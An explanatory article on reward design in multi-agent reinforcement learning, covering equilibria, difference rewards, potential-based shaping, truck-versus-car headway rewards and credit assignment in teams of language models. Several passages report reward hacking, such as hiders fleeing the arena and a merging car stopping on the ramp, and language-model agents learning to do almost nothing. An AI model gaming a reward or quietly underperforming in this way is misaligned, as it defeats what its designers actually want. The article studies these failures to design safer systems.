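# Reward design in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and why hand-written scalar rewards can produce unsafe policies

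## What is a reward function, and what changes when several agents learn at once?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, its reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) extends this method to several agents that learn at the same time in a shared environment. Researchers have applied MARL to games, traffic lights, power grids and automated vehicles. A person usually hand-writes the reward function, which is the formula that calculates the reward at each step.

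Reinforcement learning rests on the idea that a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this the reward hypothesis in their widely used textbook. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, argue that the hypothesis needs extending when there are several learners. A task for the whole system is not captured by one agent's total reward, and agents that each maximise their own total may produce a poor result together.

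### One learner on a highway ramp

A car on a highway on-ramp must merge into traffic before its lane runs out. At each step, the car observes the state, which is its own position and speed and those of nearby cars. It then chooses an action, such as accelerating, braking or changing lane. The traffic moves to a new state and the car receives a reward. The car's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one complete run, from the start of the ramp to a merge, a crash or a time limit.

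The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of its rewards over the episode. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, making the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Because the return includes later rewards, a well-trained car may give up some speed now for an easier merge five seconds later.

A typical hand-written reward for the ramp is a weighted sum:

r = w₁·progress − w₂·collisions − w₃·discomfort

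Discomfort might be measured by hard braking and sharp steering. The scalar reward combines travel time, crashes and discomfort into a single number, and the weights determine how much of one can be traded for another. Suppose that each second saved earns 1 point and a crash loses 100. If cutting into a tight gap saves two seconds, it raises the expected return whenever the chance of a crash is below 2%, and an agent that learns well will do it. The weights imply this 2% threshold even if the designer never considered it.

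*Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues, 2021) uses a reward of the same form to train automated cars in a simulator to merge among models of human drivers. The reward adds four terms: a collision penalty (weight 200), a speed term (weight 1), a term for the time gap to the car ahead (weight 4), and a penalty for lingering near the end of the ramp (weight 4). The paper also reports tests in medium traffic that varied only the collision weight. With a weight of 10, the collision rate was 0.1 and the average speed was 24.77 metres per second. With a weight of 100, there were no collisions and the speed fell to 24.09. Raising the weight to 10,000 reduced the speed to 23.62. In this simulator, preventing collisions reduced speed very little, but finding the right range of weights took trial and error.

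When only one agent learns and everything around it follows fixed rules, the reward function defines success. A policy is optimal if it achieves the highest possible expected return. The reward function may describe the designer's wishes badly, and an optimal policy may be hard to find, but which policies are optimal doesn't change as the agent learns.

### Several learners and the idea of equilibrium

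When the cars on the through lane learn as well, the standard model is the stochastic game, also called a Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of several agents, a shared set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a rule giving the probability of each next state. Both the next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of what all the agents do at that step. In most versions the agents act simultaneously, so each must choose without seeing what the others have chosen.

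The designer has to decide whether agents share a reward. Under a shared reward, every agent in the team receives the same number, such as the average over all cars. Under individual rewards, each agent receives a number computed for it alone. Mixtures are common. The merging reward in *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) combines team terms for collisions and average speeds on both lanes with a term for each car's own target speed. Even a purely individual reward depends partly on what other agents do. A through-lane car that drives faultlessly still receives the collision penalty if the ramp car swerves into it.

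For this reason "the best policy" stops being well defined. How good a policy is for one car depends on the policies of the rest, and game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium instead. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy alone. Writing Vᵢ for agent i's expected return, πᵢ* for its equilibrium policy and π₋ᵢ* for the equilibrium policies of all the others, the condition is

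Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*)

for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ.

The definition requires only stability. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) restates the standard result that every finite stochastic game has at least one such equilibrium, and adds that there are typically several, which may differ substantially in what each agent receives and in total welfare.

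An invented example with two cars shows how bad an equilibrium can be, even when both cars share the same reward. The through-lane car either opens a gap or holds its speed, and the ramp car either merges at speed or waits at the end of the ramp. Each cell gives the reward that both cars receive for that pair of actions.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Through car opens a gap | 10 | 0 |
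| Through car holds speed | −100 | 2 |

Opening and merging is an equilibrium with a reward of 10. Holding and waiting is also an equilibrium, with a reward of only 2, because if the ramp car alone switches to merging, the cars crash, and if the through car alone switches to opening a gap, it slows down for nothing. Both would remain equilibria if the 10 were replaced with 1,000, so the gap in reward between them can be arbitrarily large. The better equilibrium is also hard to reach from a poor start. With the reward at 10, merging is the ramp car's better choice only if the through car opens a gap more than about 91% of the time, and early in training, when the through car still acts partly at random, it will open a gap much less often than that.

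A central planner who controlled both cars would pick the cell worth 10. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns against applying that reasoning to separate learners. Treating a shared-reward game as a single decision problem preserves the best achievable value but discards the information about which of several optimal joint actions the agents will each select. A designer can therefore write a reward that is highest for exactly the desired behaviour and still get different behaviour from the agents.

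### Why the problem moves during training

The simplest way to train several agents is to apply a single-agent method to each one, treating the others as part of its environment. According to Garrido-Merchán, this is valid only when the other agents' policies are fixed, because the learner then faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If the others are also learning, the problem is non-stationary, meaning that an action's consequences and rewards change over time. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out, an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the physical environment stay the same, because the other agents have updated their policies.

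*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) works through the usual example, rock-paper-scissors. One player starts to favour paper, so the other learns to play scissors. The first player then adapts to scissors, and the two keep adjusting to each other.

On the ramp, the same process can undo a designer's tuning. Suppose the through-lane cars leave wide gaps early in training. A mild penalty for following too closely is then enough to keep the ramp car safe, so the designer stops adjusting the weights. Later the through-lane cars learn that closing the gaps earns them more reward, and the ramp car has to merge into half the space under the same reward function. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) makes this point: "A reward function optimized for today's co-players may fail tomorrow." It is a position paper in favour of replacing hand-written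 rewards and reports no experiment that measures how often this happens, though the mechanism follows from the definition of the game.

In one well-documented case, agents' behaviour kept changing while the reward stayed fixed. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Hiders received +1 at each step when no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers received the opposite. To give the hiders a head start, the seekers could not move for the first 40% of each episode, and nobody scored during that time.

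At first the agents just ran and chased. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began building forts out of boxes. At about 100 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and within another 10 million the hiders learned to drag the ramps away and lock them. The researchers expected no further changes, but at 380 million episodes the seekers started climbing onto boxes and riding them to the fort, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too. The scoring rule stayed the same throughout. Anyone who had inspected the hiders at 50 million episodes would have seen competent fort builders and no hint that the forts would stop working.

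The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that, in theory, agents that ignore one another's learning may fail to converge, but they can still perform satisfactorily in practice. For driving, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, see advantages in the single-agent approach because it takes less computation to train and matches the position of an automated car, which cannot read other drivers' intentions.

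Simulated mixed traffic, where learning cars share the road with models of human drivers, also removes part of the difficulty. The human-driver models used by Chen and colleagues follow fixed rules for keeping distance and changing lane, so only the automated cars change their policies during training. Real drivers adapt to the cars around them, and Rahmani and colleagues note that rule-based models of this type reproduce that adaptation poorly. A policy that appears stable in such a simulator has therefore not been tested with people who change their driving in response to it.

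### Three sources of unsafe behaviour

Here, a policy is unsafe if it causes collisions, or shifts danger or serious delay onto others, more often than the people affected would accept. When a trained fleet behaves this way, the fault may lie in any of three places, and each needs a very different fix.

**The reward measures the wrong thing.** Designers often cannot measure what they care about, so they train agents on a more convenient substitute. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) call this substitute the proxy reward, and what the designer really wants the true reward. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward. For example, a merging car trained to raise average traffic speed learned to stop on the ramp. Better learning algorithms can make reward hacking worse.

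Hide-and-seek is a harmless multi-agent example. The designers wanted the game played inside the arena, but the scoring rule depended only on whether a seeker could see a hider. Pan and colleagues recount that, without a penalty for leaving the play area, the hiders learned to run away endlessly. Baker and colleagues describe hiders shielding themselves with boxes as they left the environment, and their main set-up includes a penalty of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised OpenAI's findings at the time, adds that the hiders ran away only "in rare cases". The gap in the rule was therefore always present, but agents learned to exploit it only occasionally, so a few test runs could miss it.

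The seekers' box-riding is different because the flaw was in the environment, not the reward formula. The seekers relied on a quirk of the simulated physics, but they used it to find the hiders, which is what their reward was meant to encourage.

**The reward is right but learning falls short.** Here the agents score badly even on the reward they were trained to maximise. Chen and colleagues wanted a high total reward across all automated cars. Giving every car the team average, the obvious approach, worked reasonably well in light and medium traffic. But in the densest setting, with four to six automated cars and three to five simulated human drivers, the cars ended with a score below zero. Cars that instead received an average over themselves and their neighbours did better at all three densities. Both versions used the same four reward terms and weights, so the fault was not in the description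 of good driving, and rewriting the collision penalty would have been the wrong repair. The researchers blame credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each agent's action contributed to a joint outcome.

**Sensible individual rewards can produce a bad joint result.** Suppose every car earns points for its own speed and loses them for its own crashes. A car in the through lane earns nothing by slowing down to let another merge from the ramp, so each one keeps close to the car in front. The ramp car runs out of lane, stops, and has to enter fast traffic from a standstill or stay where it is. Maisonhaute and colleagues insist that designers judge the outcome for the whole system, since raising one agent's reward may lower another's. Longer training won't fix the problem if the cars have reached an equilibrium, because no car can then earn more reward by changing only its own driving.

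## How can each agent get a useful learning signal without changing the team's goal?

Under a shared reward, no agent can gain by lowering the team's score, because that score is its reward. But the shared reward is a noisy measure of each agent's contribution. In a fleet of fifty cars, the total at any step depends mostly on the other forty-nine, so a car may brake at the right moment and still receive a lower reward because of a crash two kilometres away. An individual reward is less noisy but can conflict with the team's goal. A car rewarded for its own speed quickly learns which actions raise it, but may also learn to close the gap that a merging car needs.

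In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center treated this dilemma as a design problem. They asked which individual rewards will produce a high score for the whole system when each agent pursues its own reward. They compared the task to anti-trust law, which changes what firms gain from certain conduct. They pointed out that a designer of artificial agents has more freedom than a regulator because the agents start with no interests of their own.

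### Factoredness and learnability

Let z be the joint action, G(z) the team's score and gᵢ(z) the reward of agent i. The reward is factored if, whenever agent i alone changes its action, its own reward and the team's score move in the same direction. Formally, for any z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does,

gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) if and only if G(z) ≥ G(z′)

Factoredness covers only changes by one agent at a time. If every agent has a factored reward and none can gain by changing its action alone, then no agent can raise the team's score alone either. A better outcome may still exist, but reaching it would require two agents to change together. For example, the two merging cars settled for a reward of 2 when they could have received 10 by both changing their actions.

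Learnability measures how clear the signal is. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, define it as how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own action, divided by how strongly it responds to everyone else's. A shared reward is always factored, but its learnability falls as the team grows. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, say that the two properties usually conflict because a reward that accounts for harm to others has to depend on what the others are doing.

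Wolpert and colleagues warn that it is not enough for individual rewards to add up to the team's score. Any change that benefits every agent then benefits the team, but an agent can still raise its own reward while lowering the others' rewards by a larger total.

### The difference reward

Their solution was to give each agent the team's score minus the score the team would have had if that agent had taken some default action:

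Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by a default)

The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so when agent i changes its action, Dᵢ changes by the same amount as G. The difference reward is therefore factored whichever default is used. Anything agent i could not affect appears in both terms and cancels.

Suppose three cars reach a junction at once. Two cars can get through, but if all three enter, the junction jams and none get through. The team score is the number of cars that get through, and the default action is to wait.

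| Cars that enter | Shared reward | Difference reward | "1 if I pass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0 for every car | −2 for every car | 0 for every car |
| Two | 2 for every car | +1 for each car that enters, 0 for the one that waits | 1 for each car that enters, 0 for the one that waits |
| One | 1 for every car | +1 for the car that enters, 0 for those that wait | 1 for the car that enters, 0 for those that wait |

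If all three cars enter, the score is 0. If any one of them had waited, the other two would have passed and the score would have been 2, so each car's difference reward is 0 − 2 = −2. If only two enter, the score is 2. It would have been 1 if either of them had waited, so each gets 2 − 1 = +1. The third car gets 0 because it waited, which is the default action.

With the "1 if I pass" reward, a car that waits always gets 0, so entering is never worse than waiting. If three cars enter every time, the junction stays jammed, but this is an equilibrium because no car can raise its own reward by waiting. Under the difference reward, this is not an equilibrium, because a car that switches to waiting raises its reward from −2 to 0.

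The waiting car gets a reward of 0 even though it kept the junction clear. It can still learn to wait, because agents learn by comparing actions and entering would have given it −2. If the default were to enter, the waiting car would get +2 and the other two cars 0, but the gap between the waiting car's two options would still be 2.

The shared reward also removes the incentive to jam the junction, and with three cars it works well enough. But suppose the team score adds up the scores from fifty such junctions, and all the other cars enter or wait at random, as they might early in training. Entering raises a car's expected reward by 0.25 under either scheme. Chance events at the other forty-nine junctions give the shared reward a standard deviation of about 5.5, but they cancel out of the difference reward. A car trained on the shared reward would need roughly 36 times as many tries to learn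 which action is better as one trained on the difference reward.

### The bar experiment

Wolpert and colleagues tested these ideas on a variant of the El Farol bar problem from economics. Each week, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors scores x·e^(−x/6), which rises until six people attend and then falls as the bar gets crowded. The team score is the sum of the seven nights' scores. Each agent keeps a running estimate of the reward for each night and increasingly favours the night with the highest estimate.

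The researchers compared three rewards: the team score, an equal share of the score for the agent's own night, and the difference reward with attending no night as the default. In a typical run where all seven nights counted equally, the average team score at week 2,000 was 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the team score as the reward, and 3.25 with equal shares. Although the equal shares add up to the team score, agents trained on them spread evenly over the week, overcrowding every night, and the team score got worse as they learned.

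Agents trained on the shared reward eventually reached the best possible score, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents trained on the difference reward. In a simpler version where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long.

The safety of the learned behaviour depends on what the team score, G, rewards. With room for only six people a night, the highest score comes from sending six agents to each of six nights and the remaining 132 to the seventh, and the difference reward led the agents to exactly that arrangement. A traffic equivalent would be a fleet that keeps the main road flowing by leaving a standing queue on one ramp. Difference rewards help agents maximise G, so if G leaves out near misses or long delays for a few people, the agents will learn to ignore them sooner.

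### Estimating a score that never happened

To calculate a difference reward, the designer needs the counterfactual score, which is the score the team would have had if the agent had acted differently. In the bar problem this takes one subtraction, because an absent agent changes the attendance on only one night. The calculation is harder in traffic, because if a car had held its speed instead of braking, the cars behind it would have reacted in turn. A simulator can replay the moment with the default action, but doing so for every car at every step soon requires a lot of computation.

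Many researchers use a learned prediction instead. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) gives COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), a 2018 method, as the standard example. COMA trains a critic network to estimate the team's return for each action an agent could take. The agent's credit is the estimate for the action it chose minus the average estimate across all its possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each one. This avoids the replays, but the credit is only as accurate as the critic's estimates.

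The choice of default doesn't affect factoredness, but it can greatly affect learnability. Tumer and Wolpert gave each of 100 agents control of one faulty measuring device and had them choose a subset whose errors cancelled out. Agents whose default was an average over their own possible actions did best. Agents on the shared reward did worse than a simple search that kept any random improvement. With up to 1,000 devices, only the agents with the averaged default, and not those with a fixed default, improved faster than random selection.

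Continuous actions such as steering angles often have no obvious default. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws one at random from the agent's past actions and uses a critic to estimate the score.

Removing an agent altogether can also create a situation that never occurs in normal use. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team in which several agents each examine one region of a scan and another agent writes the report. To measure one agent's credit, the researchers deleted its findings and had the report written again. The change in score depended partly on how well the writing agent handled missing input, which it would not face in practice. Deleting a car from a line of traffic could similarly distort the credit, because the cars behind would encounter a gap that real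 traffic would have closed.

### Adding hints without moving the goal

Designers also speed up learning with reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that looks helpful. A ramp car might earn a bonus for every metre it moves towards the merge point. But careless bonuses can change the goal. If an agent gains by approaching a target and loses nothing by retreating, it can collect the bonus forever by going back and forth.

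Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor as in the return. Over a long run, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

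Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The total depends only on where the agent started, so it gives no policy an advantage over another. If the episode stops at step T, a term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, so the designer has to set the potential to zero at every state where an episode can end. Otherwise a car that crashes close to the merge point would keep some of the bonus for getting there.

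Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based reward shaping leaves a single agent's optimal policies unchanged. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the result to several agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping shifts an agent's return by the same constant whichever policy it follows. An agent that could not gain by switching policies before shaping still can't, so the set of Nash equilibria stays the same however many agents receive shaping.

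*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves a converse, that for any shaping function without this form, there may be a game whose equilibria it changes. In deterministic environments, *ARMS* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for automatically generated rewards if they preserve the ordering given by the original rewards. The potentials must also depend only on the state. Garrido-Merchán considers giving an agent a bonus when another agent does well. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, giving both players the sum of their rewards creates a different game whose only equilibrium is mutual cooperation, which may be what the designer wants.

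Agents can reach a different equilibrium even when the game's equilibria stay the same. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a small two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky branch. On the risky branch, both agents pick a or b, and they receive 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. The game has three equilibria: taking the safe branch, matching on a, and matching on b. They trained agents 100 times under each of four conditions.

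| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The best outcome (10) in 72% of runs |
| Potentials that favour matching | The best outcome in every run |
| Potentials that favour mismatching | The safe branch (9), never the best outcome |
| A plain bonus for mismatching | The mismatch (−10) |

Even the badly chosen potentials could not make the mismatch stable, because it was not an equilibrium of the original game. They still steered the agents away from the best outcome. In this kind of learning, potentials have the same effect as starting the agent with optimistic estimates for some states, so they change which states it tries early on. Its partner then has different experiences and learns something different too.

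With the bad potentials, these agents scored only one point less, because the safe branch was worth almost as much as the best outcome. On a road the difference could be much larger. If through-lane cars open gaps in one equilibrium but hold their speed in another while ramp cars wait at a standstill, the theorem applies equally to both. Shaping that meets the theorem's conditions may still lead a fleet to the worse equilibrium, so the designer has to test the policies the agents learn.

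### Merging cars and their neighbours

Chen and colleagues, whose merging cars failed in dense traffic when each received the team average, reduced the noise without calculating any counterfactuals. They gave each automated car the average reward of a small group, made up of the car itself and its neighbours:

rᵢ = (1/|νᵢ|) Σ rⱼ, summed over every car j in the group νᵢ

A car could observe at most five neighbours, all within 150 metres, on the grounds that more distant vehicles have little influence on it. That is plausible for a single ramp, but this reward is not strictly factored, because a car whose hard braking sends a wave of slowing traffic beyond its neighbours is not penalised for the delay further back.

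The cars trained for 2 million steps with three random seeds. Light traffic had one to three automated cars and as many simulated human drivers, and medium traffic had two to four of each. Cars with the neighbourhood reward scored higher and learned faster than cars with the team average.

That comparison measured total reward. The collision rates come from separate tests, some of which used a safety supervisor, a program that projects vehicles' paths several steps ahead and replaces a car's chosen action if it predicts a collision. Chen and colleagues also tested three other learning algorithms, all trained on the team average.

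| Method | Light | Medium | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood reward, no supervisor | 0 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Neighbourhood reward, supervisor looking 8 steps ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Team average, MAA2C | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Team average, MAACKTR | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Team average, MAPPO | 0 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

In dense traffic, the neighbourhood reward had the lowest collision rate even without the supervisor, but only by a small margin. In medium traffic, MAPPO with the team average had a lower rate. The algorithms differ in more than their rewards, so these figures are weak evidence that local credit prevents crashes, and the supervisor had a clearer effect.

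It probably also helps to explain why collisions disappeared in medium traffic when the researchers raised the collision weight. The full results include the weight of 200 that they used in their other tests:

| Collision weight | 10 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average speed (m/s) | 24.77 | 24.09 | 24.08 | 23.69 | 23.62 |

The result for a weight of 200 matches the one for cars with the 8-step supervisor to two decimal places. Without the supervisor, cars trained with the same weight had a collision rate of 0.07 and averaged only 20.30 metres per second. The researchers therefore seem to have left the supervisor on while they varied the weight. If so, the figures do not show that a penalty of 100 or more prevents collisions by itself.

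Better credit assignment could not make up for a missing reward term either. When Chen and colleagues added more through lanes, the cars began changing lanes often and unnecessarily, which was unsafe. None of the four reward terms discouraged this, so the researchers added a fifth that penalized every lane change. Merging studies still use similar terms. *CARGO* (2026) sums much the same four original terms into a team reward, but also gives each car a separate cost function.

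### When each action changes almost nothing

Besides noise from other agents, short time steps can weaken the learning signal. *Hybrid Differential Reward* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied cars that choose a new action every tenth of a second. In one step, a car accelerating at 1 metre per second squared travels only 5 millimetres further than one holding its speed. A reward based on position or speed is therefore almost the same for both actions, and random variation in the traffic easily hides the difference.

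Their reward had two main parts. One was based on a potential that rose as a car approached the end of the road section and its target lane. The other gave a car 1 point whenever it accelerated, or held its speed at 28 metres per second or more. The researchers also added terms for traffic flow, short times to collision and frequent lane changes. They averaged the cars' individual terms, so every car still received a team reward.

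They tested it on a simulated four-lane road, 250 metres long, using three learning algorithms. With QMIX, collisions quickly fell to near zero only under their reward. With MAPPO, only their reward produced effective cooperation. Training with MADDPG was unstable under every reward, though theirs still scored highest. Subtracting a running average from the reward, a common way to reduce noise, made the results worse. Under MADDPG, that version had the highest collision rate of all, at 0.145 per hour.

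Han and colleagues prove that the potential-based part of the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The proof doesn't cover the bonus for accelerating, which depends on the action and can change which policies are optimal. The formula used in the experiments also leaves out the discount factor that the proof requires. The simulations show that the combined reward worked well on this road, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it preserved the original goal. The acceleration bonus is an obvious thing to test in heavier traffic, where braking is often the safest action.

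### Lazy agents in teams of language models

A shared reward can also teach an agent to do very little. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), Sunehag, Lever and colleagues at DeepMind called this the lazy agent problem. Once one agent can do the job, its partner's exploratory actions mostly lower the team's score, so the partner learns to avoid interfering. They trained a network to split the team's expected return into a separate value for each agent, which improved results on a range of tasks.

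The same problem also occurs in language models. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined ReMA, a system in which one agent plans how to solve a maths problem and another carries out the steps. Every turn in the agents' dialogue received the same credit, based only on whether the final answer was right. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one of that agent's messages and recorded how much the predictions for the next message changed. During training, the second agent's influence fell almost to zero. That agent often left its reply blank or just repeated the plan.

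This laziness hurt performance. On 500 maths problems, the pair's score fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% afterwards. Across seven maths benchmarks, the trained pair averaged 51.97%, compared with 55.08% for a single agent trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the cause to the learning algorithm, which divided the signal from each dialogue by its number of turns. If a two-turn dialogue and a six-turn dialogue both end in the right answer, each turn of the short one receives three times as much reinforcement. Dialogues with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter, so training favoured them. Removing the division helped but did not solve the problem. The researchers also rewarded messages that influenced later ones, and taught the second agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that helped. The average rose to 58.43%.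 A message can have a large influence and still be wrong, so the influence bonus is not factored, and the reward for a correct final answer has to counteract it when it favours wrong messages.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward much closer to the original difference reward. One agent, the Thinker, writes out reasoning, and another, the Solver, gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it works alone, so the Thinker gets no credit if its reasoning doesn't improve the score. The Solver needs a different rule, because without the Solver there would be no answer to score.

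In the main comparison, this method beat a shared reward on the 500-problem set by 1 to 2.2 percentage points with all four models tested. Results elsewhere were mixed, and one model's score on a set of competition problems fell from 57.5% to 45%. The method also used extra computation to score the Solver alone, so the comparison was not quite even. In Chen and colleagues' driving simulations, the shared reward became ineffective as the number of cars grew, but a shared reward is much less noisy in a team of two.

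Li and colleagues also prove that subtracting a counterfactual score leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, as long as that score doesn't depend on what the agent just did. The subtraction reduces noise only if the counterfactual predicts the team's score well enough. At the three-car junction, for example, if the team score covers only that junction and the other two cars enter at random, the difference reward varies more than the shared reward. If the team score includes even one more such junction, the shared reward varies more.

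Larger teams of language models should benefit more from individual credit. *LangMARL* (2026) uses a language model to assign credit to each agent, and reports a clear drop in performance on two cooperative games when all agents receive the same reward instead. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) cites runs of up to 1,500 coordinated steps in Kimi's Agent Swarm, where a single reward at the end gives very little information about any one decision. Research on the multi-agent case is still limited. Only four of the 56 core methods that *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys for assigning credit in language-model training were designed for several agents.

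In these systems, a coordinating agent may also decide how many other agents to start. To judge whether an extra agent was worth starting, the designer has to estimate how the run would have gone without it, including how the remaining agents would have divided the work.

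## What changes when the agents differ from one another?

The three cars at the junction were interchangeable because any two could have swapped places without changing the value of a plan. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) turns this idea into a definition. Two agents have the same type if exchanging them, with matching changes to states, actions and observations, exchanges their expected returns under every joint policy. The paper shows that agents can differ in type even when they all receive the same reward, as a car and a truck might.

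Researchers call agents heterogeneous when they differ from one another. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five kinds of difference: what an agent observes, how its surroundings affect it, how it affects them, what reward it receives, and what policy it follows. The second and third both depend largely on the agent's body, so the five kinds reduce to four broad differences in body, information, goals and learned behaviour. A single reward formula can fail in a different way for each.

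### A truck with a car's reward

Many driving rewards include a bonus for keeping a particular time headway, which is the time between the vehicle in front passing a point and the follower passing it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, based their bonus on human driving. They took 1,341 car-following episodes from recordings of a motorway near San Francisco, fitted a lognormal curve to the headways, and used the height of the curve as the bonus for a headway of h seconds:

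f(h) = 1/(hσ√(2π)) · exp(−(ln h − μ)²/(2σ²)), with μ = 0.4226 and σ = 0.4365

The bonus peaks at about 0.66 when the headway is 1.26 seconds. *Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car Following Model* (2022) reuses this curve.

That headway is far too short for a heavy truck. *CMV Driving Tips*, from the US trucking regulator FMCSA, advises drivers of typical tractor-trailers to leave 4 seconds, or 5 seconds above 40 mph. A truck that followed the 5-second advice would earn a bonus of 0.0045, less than a hundredth of the maximum.

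According to FMCSA, a loaded tractor-trailer travelling at 55 mph takes about 60 metres to stop, and a car takes about 41. Suppose a truck follows a car at that speed with a headway of 1.26 seconds, and the car brakes as hard as it can. Allowing for the car's length, the gap is about 26 metres. The truck needs 19 metres more than the car to stop, so it has to start braking within about 0.3 seconds to avoid a collision. A second car in the truck's place would have 1.1 seconds. An automated truck might react in time on a dry road, but it would have almost no margin for rain or ice.

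Zhu and colleagues also included a safety penalty based on time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The penalty applies below 7 seconds and grows as the time shrinks. But if both vehicles are moving at the same speed, the gap isn't closing and the penalty is zero, however close they are. A truck trained on this reward would learn to keep its distance only if the vehicles ahead braked hard often enough during training.

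The same weights can also affect different vehicles differently. In the simulator used in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), the truck can accelerate at no more than 0.1 metres per second squared, while the limit for Zhu and colleagues' cars is 3. After slowing by 5 metres per second, the truck needs 50 seconds to regain its speed and loses 125 metres of progress. The car needs under 2 seconds and loses about 4 metres. With the same weight on progress, the truck loses 30 times as much progress reward by braking, so it has a much stronger incentive not to brake.

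Writing one reward for cars and another for trucks would not fully solve the problem, because trucks also differ from one another. A braking rule from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires most new truck tractors to stop from 60 mph within 250 feet (76 metres) when fully loaded, but allows a few very heavy models 310 feet. Making the desired gap a parameter of the formula is more flexible. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) does this to represent cautious and aggressive drivers, and a designer could set the same parameter from each vehicle's stopping distance.

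### What an agent cannot see

Two identical cars approach a junction at the same speed. One has a clear view, but a parked van blocks the other's view of the crossing road. If the reward is a speed bonus minus a collision penalty, both cars earn the same amount as long as nothing emerges from behind the van. The second car can learn only from crashes that its approach is dangerous, and crashes may be rare in training.

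In *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020) instead penalised risk at every step. Their method assumes an unseen vehicle is approaching at the maximum allowed speed from just beyond the visible part of each crossing lane. The car avoids the penalty if it can still stop before the crossing point, or clear it before the imagined vehicle arrives. In simulation, this reward produced safer driving than a reward based only on collisions and successful crossings, and less overcautious driving than a set of fixed rules. All cars can use the same formula because the reward depends on what each one can see.

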